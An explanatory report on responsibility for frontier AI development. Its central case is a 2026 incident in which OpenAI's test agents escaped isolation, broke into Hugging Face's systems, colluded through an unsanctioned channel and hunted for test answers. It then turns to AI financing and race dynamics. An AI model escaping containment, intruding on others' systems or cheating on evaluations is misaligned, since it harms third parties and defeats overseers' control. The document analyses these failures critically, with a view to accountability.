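# Who Answers for the Conditions of Frontier AI Development, and Where Self-Regulation by AI Labs Falls Short

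## What does it mean to answer for the conditions under which frontier AI is built?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. The companies that do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers or labs. A developer needs money from investors and compute, which is the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. It also has a board, faces rivals that may release a better model first, and is subject to whatever laws its government has passed. All of these parties influence how a model is built, but none decides it alone, so it is hard to say who should answer when something goes wrong. Developers have written many of the safety rules themselves, and a test that got out of hand at OpenAI in July 2026 gave people a specific case for judging whether that is enough.

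### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools.) Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software, and it had left off safeguards that it fits to its public products to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay cut off from the internet, but they found a way out and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts.

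Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, contained it and published that disclosure on 16 July, without knowing whose model was behind it. An alert went off inside OpenAI on 19 July. By OpenAI's account, its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Accounts differ a little on how OpenAI learned this, but in all of them Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI as having learned of the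 attack from Hugging Face.

Two long reports followed on 26 August, one from OpenAI and one from the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarised the outside groups' findings that about 1,200 agents, each running in a separate environment, had used an unsanctioned channel to work together. But OpenAI had commissioned this investigation, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July.

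That limit matters because some of the most awkward facts come from earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that in late May one of the company's teams had seen agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up OpenAI's technical report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The outside investigators had no mandate to examine those weeks, so the public relies heavily on OpenAI for information about them.

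OpenAI also conceded that it had not used monitoring on these tests, though it already did so on much of its other work. It estimated that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is based on the system OpenAI was running in August, after it had studied the incident, so it is weaker evidence of what the July system would have caught.

### Who could answer for it?

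The engineers who set up the tests are the most obvious people to hold responsible, but they were following OpenAI's normal practice of reducing safeguards to measure a model's full ability. Executives decide how fast research goes and how much of it the company monitors, and a board can question or replace them. Investors and chip suppliers are further removed. They made the research possible, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that either knew of the tests. The state can require safeguards by law, and Gabriela Ramos, who oversaw the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, places most of the responsibility on it. In her view, a company that cannot contain its agents may be negligent, but a government that fails to act commits the more serious offence, because citizens elected it to keep them safe.

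Answering for something involves more than explaining it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which has three conditions. Outsiders must be able to see what the agent did, a competent body must be able to make the agent justify it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. OpenAI went a fair way towards meeting the first condition by publishing a good deal that embarrassed it. But it chose its outside investigators and the dates they could examine, and publishing a report does not put a lab before a body that can demand further answers and act on them.

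### Structural risk

A more careful engineer at OpenAI in May might have prevented the breach, but *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) warns against ending the inquiry there. Analysts at the time sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person uses a system for a bad purpose, and accident, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to changing the culprit's motives or making the engineer more competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, which arises from the environment and incentives surrounding the people who make the decisions. They argued that in many situations, changing how one party behaves would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

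Their best example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the death a plain accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking for reasons that a better vision system would not have removed: they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

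The Hugging Face incident looks like an accident in this scheme. OpenAI explains it largely in technical terms, saying that training had rewarded agents for cheating and that agents seldom gave up on tasks they could not solve. Commercial pressure may also have played a part, but OpenAI's account does not establish that. The structural question is still worth asking, because somebody decided to monitor some work and not the rest, and deadlines and budgets influence such decisions.

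The structural conditions of frontier AI are the financing, incentives and control under which developers work, as distinct from any single decision they make.

Financing covers who pays and what they expect in return. A developer has to pay for a training run before it can sell anything the run produces, and Ramos observes that returns have not so far justified the cash each round of training requires. This gives the developer a reason to keep to its schedule. OpenAI reported significant cost and delay when it paused some training after the incident.

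Incentives are the rewards and penalties for a choice, whether or not anyone states them. The Uber engineers had a reason to disable the brake, even though nobody ordered them to, as far as the published account shows.

Control means the power to direct, stop or replace those who run a developer. (This report uses "containment" and "oversight", not "control", for keeping a model within bounds.) In its July statement, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new restrictions. Such a committee has a share of control if it can overrule the executives, but not if it can only listen to them.

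### Four senses of "responsible"

People can easily misunderstand each other when they argue about responsibility, because the word has several meanings. In its most basic sense, being responsible for something means having caused it. OpenAI's agents and the staff who started the tests were both responsible for the breach in this sense, but that doesn't show whether anyone behaved badly.

Blame usually also requires that the person acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation, as the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) explains in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. Someone who was excusably ignorant can escape all or part of the blame, so the May observations matter a great deal. Leaders who allowed the tests to resume in July without knowing what another team had seen may have an excuse, unless finding out was their job. The company has a weaker excuse, because people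 inside OpenAI did know, and Young allows that a corporation can count as a single agent for this purpose.

Legal liability overlaps with blame but is not the same. Under strict liability, a person must pay for harm they neither intended nor could have prevented, as when their property accidentally damages someone else's. Conduct can also be reckless without breaking any statute. Whether OpenAI is liable for the July attack is a question for the courts, and the California Attorney General's claims are so far allegations.

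In the remaining sense, being responsible means having a duty to see that things go well from now on. Parents are responsible for their children in this way, and teachers for their pupils, without having done anything wrong. OpenAI accepted such a duty when it promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. A legislator could have one too, even without having heard of Hugging Face before July.

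### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials, described the "problem of many hands." When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to find anyone responsible for the outcome as a whole. OpenAI's account of its early warnings gives a small example of this problem. One group saw the signs in May and another handled the outage in July, and the people who could have stopped the tests did not receive information that might have led them to do so.

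Young studied the same difficulty on a much larger scale, in the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought garments through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised a chain of subcontracting factories. When conditions in a factory are bad, the owner can say that buyers higher up the chain force prices down, and the retailer can say that it does not own the factory. Both may be telling the truth, but that does not help the workers. In AI, an engineer might similarly point to a deadline, an executive to a rival, and an investor might say that investors do not run tests.

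Young's answer is the social connection model. Everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change the process, even though nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular contribution. This responsibility carries no blame, and people can discharge it only by acting together. Young did not mean the model to replace fault and liability. For example, a factory manager who has workers beaten is guilty of a crime, but the manager's guilt does not relieve the retailer of responsibility.

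In her later book, *Responsibility for Justice*, she added four considerations for working out what each participant should do. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, lists them as power, privilege, interest and collective ability. In frontier AI, power (the capacity to influence the process) might point to executives, large investors, chip suppliers and governments. Privilege might point to those who gain most from present arrangements, such as shareholders. Those with an interest in change would include people and organisations harmed by the process, such as Hugging Face, since Young was explicit that victims can share the responsibility. Collective ability might belong to people who can act through an existing organisation, such as a developer's staff or a group of pension funds.

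Applying Young's model to AI development stretches it somewhat, because she was concerned with structures that put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation. A race to build AI may impose risks on people who never agreed to them, but showing that this is injustice in her sense requires further argument. Her account of how duties can arise without blame carries over more easily.

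The main objection is that a duty shared by everyone may bind no one. If each participant can wait for the others, nobody in particular has failed when nothing happens. Young recognised a version of this worry in 2005, when she asked whether all participants are equally responsible and admitted that nobody can work on every unjust process they take part in. She replied that degrees of responsibility depend largely on the power to influence the process, and left the rest for later work, where the four considerations give a fuller reply.

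They give a reason to expect more of a chip supplier than of someone who uses a chatbot, but they do not provide anyone to check whether the supplier has done more. On Gunnemyr's reading, the duty is also discretionary. Parents must see to it that their children learn to swim, for example, but may largely choose how and when. That discretion seems right for families but rather loose for companies worth many billions of dollars. Young's own discussion of labour standards suggests a remedy, which is for the state to set minimum standards. She notes the usual argument for this, that decent employers then need not fear that less scrupulous ones will undersell them.

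Gunnemyr raises a different objection, that taking part in a process is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a duty to change it. Someone who has no part in a harmful trade but could easily curb it still seems to have a duty to do so. If he is right, a government cannot excuse itself by saying that it neither funds nor builds frontier models. Marin, in *Structural Responsibility*, accepts that people in different positions have different responsibilities, but she disputes some of the usual justifications, including those based on the benefits people receive or how much influence they have. So Young's four considerations are a reasonable guide to whom to ask first, but whether they explain why is contested.

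### Self-regulation and the case for and against it

Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and enforce themselves, individually or as an industry. A code of conduct is a set of promises that several companies make together, usually without legal penalties. A safety framework is one developer's published rules on which risks require which safeguards before the developer trains or releases a model. Internal governance consists of the boards, committees, trusts, voting rights and procedures through which a company governs itself. In supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules under the authority of a public regulator. Rost describes the labs' voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems, and also as the weakest institutional design among the six arrangements he compared.

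The best general reason for self-regulation is that developers know most about their own systems. In the July incident, for example, Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack from its own records but could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI could, and it could also examine what its agents had written while they worked, which outsiders could study only with its cooperation. Regulators are much less equipped to assess these systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest practical obstacle to changing incentives by law was regulators' lack of resources and competence. Ramos, who wants governments to take charge, concedes that assessing frontier models quickly would require a massive investment in public expertise.

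But developers profit from the systems they are judging, and Ramos argues that companies in that position should not be the only ones to assess a product's risks and decide how much risk society should accept. Her argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. A developer that delays a model bears much of the loss from the delay itself, while other people may bear much of the harm if it goes ahead. Hugging Face stood to gain nothing from the test that led to the break-in, yet it had to investigate, rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials.

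The incident also slightly weakens the argument from knowledge. OpenAI had the relevant information in May and did not act on it in time, so a developer that knows the most about a system may still fail to use that knowledge. Even where developers' expertise is real, it is a better reason to have them help write the rules than to let them judge their own compliance.

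## Who pays for frontier AI, and what does the money require?

How long a developer can wait before training or releasing a model depends partly on its bills. Outsiders had to piece these together from leaks and press releases until 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. A prospectus must disclose a company's financial results, debts and large contracts, and investors can sue over false statements in it. OpenAI has filed one only confidentially, so its figures come from its executives or from reporters' unnamed sources.

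### Where the money comes from

Venture firms, other private funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, buy shares in a developer before it lists on a stock exchange. Singapore's GIC co-led a 2026 funding round for Anthropic with Capital Group, Coatue and three others. Some small savers also had money in the company through funds open to them. One such fund had about 18 percent of its assets in Anthropic before the listing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

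Large technology companies also invest in the labs they supply and compete with. Amazon has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic while competing with it to sell AI models. They can draw on profits and long credit histories to build data centres, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely on others, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* explained. In June, Google was planning to raise another $80 billion for its own AI work, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

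Lenders now supply very large sums. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to a $63 billion deal to finance a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic.

Customers also fund frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to its amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The quarterly figures are unaudited. Annualised, that quarter's revenue is about $68 billion.

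OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources. Unless the two reports measured different things, one of them is wrong, and Friar's statement supports the lower figure.

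Anthropic has also had public shareholders since November. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above its initial price range, and raised a record $81.3 billion. Six companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) put the company's value at the sale price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. The share price later fell below $83, but by December it was 45 percent above that level. The new shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders.

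OpenAI has not gone public. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, and the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. By 1 December it had cut its latest funding round to at most $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

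### How a supplier's investment comes back as sales

In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services. Critics call this kind of arrangement circular.

Suppose a cloud company pays a developer $1 billion for shares. The developer uses the money to rent the cloud company's data centres, and the cloud company records the rent as sales. The cloud company has its billion back, less the cost of running the machines, and still owns the shares. The developer trains a better model on the rented machines, and if customers like the model, the shares become more valuable. The cloud company can also use the developer's long contract to justify building more data centres, which the developer may then rent too.

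Sellers in many industries finance their customers. This isn't improper in itself, but it can make sales look healthier than they would if every customer had to find its own money. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explained. But Amazon's $13 billion covers only about 12 percent of that, and most of the rest will have to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

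Anthropic's deal with Broadcom, which makes the specialised AI chips that Google designs, is more tightly circular. Anthropic leases equipment from Broadcom and can pay the quarterly rent with up to $42 billion of convertible notes instead of cash. These notes are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. They normally carry 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying as it falls due. Rijo (2026) described these terms in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, using the contracts filed with the prospectus.

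If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, new notes carry 13 percent interest and Broadcom may convert them into shares at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year. Other suppliers also tie their funding to growth. Google can make $30 billion of funding conditional on revenue targets, and Amazon will lend up to $15 billion in instalments linked to how much computing capacity comes into use. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how easily a delayed model would make it miss them.

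Broadcom could lose more than chip orders if Anthropic slowed down. It has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic stops paying its rent, which could eventually cost Broadcom about $43 billion. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, noted that such guarantees may protect each lender while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

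The cloud companies' interests are more mixed. If Anthropic delayed a model, Google might sell more of its own. But Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the November sale price, so neither would want the company to stall for long. Most of Anthropic's business partners hold non-voting shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Amazon has no seat on the board. These partners can still influence Anthropic through the price and conditions of the funding they provide.

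### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank in its October prospectus, and journalists who added up the contracts got different totals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites Reuters's September figure of at least $518 billion, based on an earlier draft, and MarketWatch's October figure of up to $807 billion, which included some spending that might not happen. In its November amendment, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that it expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

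Anthropic's largest contracts differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the company. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) gathered their terms from the prospectus and the business press.

| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Equipment leases |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033; owed even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
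| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice from March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036; owed even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026; owed even if Anthropic does not use the capacity |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | To 2033 |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | To 2034 |

Anthropic can cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But about 80 percent of its own revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It acknowledged in its prospectus that it must increase revenue rapidly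 to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow.

Anthropic's sales also depend on a few large partners. About 48 percent of its first-half revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many businesses use Claude through a cloud service they already have, so this revenue did not come from just three customers. About 250 customers each spent more than $10 million over the past year. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the three companies whose contracts Anthropic cannot easily leave.

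Anthropic's reported net loss is a poor measure of how strained its finances are. The loss was $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mainly because the company's convertible notes became more valuable as the company did. Accounting rules treat that increase as a loss, although it involved no cash payment. The third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of the business. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

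Selling access to existing models is very profitable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated that in the first half of the year Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and partners' fees. Most of its compute went to training, research and internal use. This somewhat qualifies Ramos's remark that returns had not yet justified the cost of training, at least for Anthropic, where revenue from current models already pays for much of the work on the next ones.

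### What would a long pause cost?

The pressure on Anthropic can be gauged by comparing what it has promised to pay with what it earns. The October estimates put its commitments at about $800 billion, which is about 12 years of revenue at an annualised rate of about $68 billion. The November total raises this to 13 years. With commitments that large, the company might seem unable to stop for a month.

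Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, which is close to one year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $447.5 billion of the total falls due by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as financing and permits, or on contracts that one side may end. Even under the firm cloud contracts, Anthropic pays only as the supplier delivers the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

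Anthropic owes most of this money whether it pauses or not, so the cost of a pause is the revenue it would lose, which depends on what it stops doing. If it stopped training new models, it could keep selling the current ones. It might even sell more for a while. It told investors that customers wanted more computing capacity than it had, and chips no longer needed for training could serve some of those customers. Withdrawing a model that businesses already use would reduce revenue much sooner.

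If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing but did not fall, the company would take in about $288 billion between October 2026 and the end of 2030, $160 billion less than the commitments due by then. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised about $79 billion more in the public share sale and $26 billion in the private one. On paper, it could cover the gap and have nearly $80 billion left for four years of salaries and everything else. That would be uncomfortable, but the company could still afford to stop for a month.

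Assuming flat revenue is probably too optimistic for a pause of several years, because customers would leave for better models, but it is too pessimistic for a short one, since Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's recent sales suggest how much a new model matters. They surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then levelled off, which people familiar with the matter blamed largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. A pause of a few months therefore looks affordable for Anthropic, but a pause of several years looks dangerous unless its rivals stop too.

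### Does having more money make it easier to wait?

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports a message from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, on the day its shares began trading. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to train and release its systems, and would not give in to business or political pressure. He said a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing."

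A developer with enough cash to cover two years of expenses can postpone a launch without first asking its lenders for leniency, while one that needs new money next month may have to show investors a new model. Anthropic told investors that money from the share sale could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding, which would reduce its dependence on suppliers that want it to grow.

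But Anthropic raised much of this money to spend on compute, and it has warned that it may need more money sooner than expected. Amodei's promise would also be harder to keep after a bad year than it is to make on the day of a record share sale. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the prospectus contains a weaker promise than Amodei's. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

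Business customers may give AI developers another reason to be careful. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* that these customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, and that its president, Greg Brockman, has said winning them involves building confidence in the technology and becoming a dependable long-term partner. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or delete its files, and if the bank can leave at short notice, the developer has to keep earning its trust.

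The bank, however, is mostly paying for its own safety. Hugging Face had not paid for the test that broke into its systems, and the damage could occur without harming any client. Customers also dislike delays and high prices, and some were already looking for cheaper models in June. Their money probably makes developers more careful about reliability and security, but does much less to make them careful about harm to people who aren't customers.

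### Has financing changed a safety decision?

The contracts show that Anthropic has a motive to keep growing, but not that it or any other developer has skipped a test or released a model early because of an investor, lender or supplier. Evidence of that could be an internal message, testimony from someone involved in the decision, or at least a safeguard that a company dropped just before a funding deadline. The published accounts of these deals contain no such evidence, but that is only mildly reassuring because outsiders would be unlikely to see it if it existed.

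In the clearest public link between money and a safety decision, safety concerns may have delayed fundraising. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that Altman cited concerns about safety when he ruled out a 2026 listing. If that was his real reason, OpenAI put off raising a large sum of money for the sake of safety. Reports of weak investor interest later in the autumn suggest that a listing might have been difficult anyway, but they came after his announcement and so do not show that he was making excuses. OpenAI's costly pause in training after the Hugging Face incident also suggests that safety can outweigh money in the company's decisions.

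Anthropic's own plans may pose a harder test. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that its business depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the November amendment, it added that it may "imminently" reach the point its safety framework defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Reaching that point could bring extra safety rules into force, and Anthropic would then have to decide how strictly to apply them to the work it has asked investors to pay for.

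## Why can competition make a careful developer less careful?

A company that fears losing to faster rivals, as Anthropic does, can sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still refuse to go first.

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down for safety or keep racing. A would most like to race while B slows down, since it could then take B's customers and investors. Its second choice is for both to slow down, its third is for both to race, and its last is to slow down while B races. Whatever B does, A does better by racing. B is in the same position, so both race, although each would prefer that both slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

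A need not be greedy to rank the outcomes this way. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each lab may keep going because it thinks itself more careful than its competitors. He also recalls a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, because none could be confident the others would follow.

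### How much safety can the leader afford?

The prisoner's dilemma explains why a developer might cut safety, but not by how much. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model to work this out. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will avoid disaster if it wins. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins.

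A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the team dislikes the rival's win, from 0 if it does not mind who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap, d. The leader would choose complete safety if it had no rivals. But the second team can overtake a very safe leader by taking fewer precautions, so the leader has to consider the second team's options:

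- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team can expect s(1 − e).
- To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − d, and it can then expect almost s − d.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set safety no higher than d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

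With a gap of 0.2, the risk of disaster depends heavily on e:

| Dislike of a rival's win (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader insisted on safety of 0.6, the second team could expect 0.3 by letting the leader win and almost 0.4 by overtaking. It would overtake, and the winning AI would have safety of just under 0.4. The leader's extra caution would have lost it the race without making anyone safer.

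Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random. More teams usually mean more danger, because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. More surprisingly, so does more information. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and e = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
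| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know where it stands in the race cannot tell whether cutting safety would help it win. Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When teams care little about who wins and capability matters little, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

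Developers publish their models' test scores, so frontier AI is probably closest to the bottom row. That is not enough reason for them to keep the scores secret. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and their finding is about knowing rivals' capabilities, not their precautions.

### Is the real race like this?

In the model, the first team to finish wins for good, but real developers release one AI system after another, and a developer that falls behind can catch up. When competitors meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's recklessness in the next round, which gives both some reason to be careful. If AI became good enough at building its own successors that an early lead kept growing, competition would be much closer to a single race.

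The weakest assumption is that safety has a fixed cost. Monitoring the July tests would probably have taken OpenAI less time than the pause in training that followed them. But a developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses those months of sales whether or not the model was dangerous. Competition should therefore discourage slow and expensive precautions the most, and have much less effect on those that also prevent mistakes that would set the developer back.

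The winner has not taken everything so far either, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have large revenues. If money were all that mattered, e would probably be well below 1. But developers may also fear what a rival would do with a very powerful system, and governments have similar fears about one another.

The model is too optimistic in assuming that every team suffers fully from a disaster, including one it causes itself. Real developers can leave others to bear part of the damage, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. That gives the second team more reason to take risks, so the leader would have to accept even less safety than d/e.

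For these reasons, the 80 percent is not a forecast. The more useful lesson is that a leader's caution depends on how close its nearest rival is and how badly each wants to beat the other, as well as on its own values.

### What if developers only need reassurance?

The prisoner's dilemma rests on A's preference for racing while B slows down. But A might think an AI disaster so likely, or so terrible, that it would rather both slowed down. It would then be in an assurance game, where each side will slow down if it is confident that the other will too. Here is how A might value each outcome in the two games, with 4 as the best:

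| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the assurance game, with these numbers, A should slow down if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, but in the prisoner's dilemma A should race even if it is sure B will slow down.

It is hard to tell which of the two games the developers are in. In both, a developer that expects its rival to race will race too, so their racing doesn't show which game it is. Their calls for a general slowdown don't show it either, because in both games a developer benefits when its rival slows down.

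An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma differ in what A would do once it had good evidence that B had slowed down. In an assurance game, A would slow down too, and inspections might be enough to keep the agreement going. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would speed up unless someone could punish it. Useful evidence would therefore include what a developer does after inspectors confirm that a rival has stopped, what it assumes about such a moment in its internal plans, and whether it supports penalties that would apply to itself. OpenAI's pause after the July incident was a poor test because it covered only some training and rivals could not verify it.

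Two developers may also have different preferences. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. Under some conditions, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, as in the assurance game. Under others, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. A leader that sincerely wanted to slow down would then be wrong to trust the laggard to do the same.

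### What developers and their staff say

Anthropic's description of its position closely resembles an assurance game. In an essay that Felstead quotes, the company said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that pausing alone would mostly change who was ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as containing the same condition.

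More than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta made a similar point in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

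According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, so it was not a revolt against management. Some signatories were blunter than the text, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for an immediate slowdown. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was necessary because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a more capable group of agents behaving like those in the Hugging Face incident could cause catastrophic damage. He promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, but he wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He argued that with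 coordination, they could gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage.

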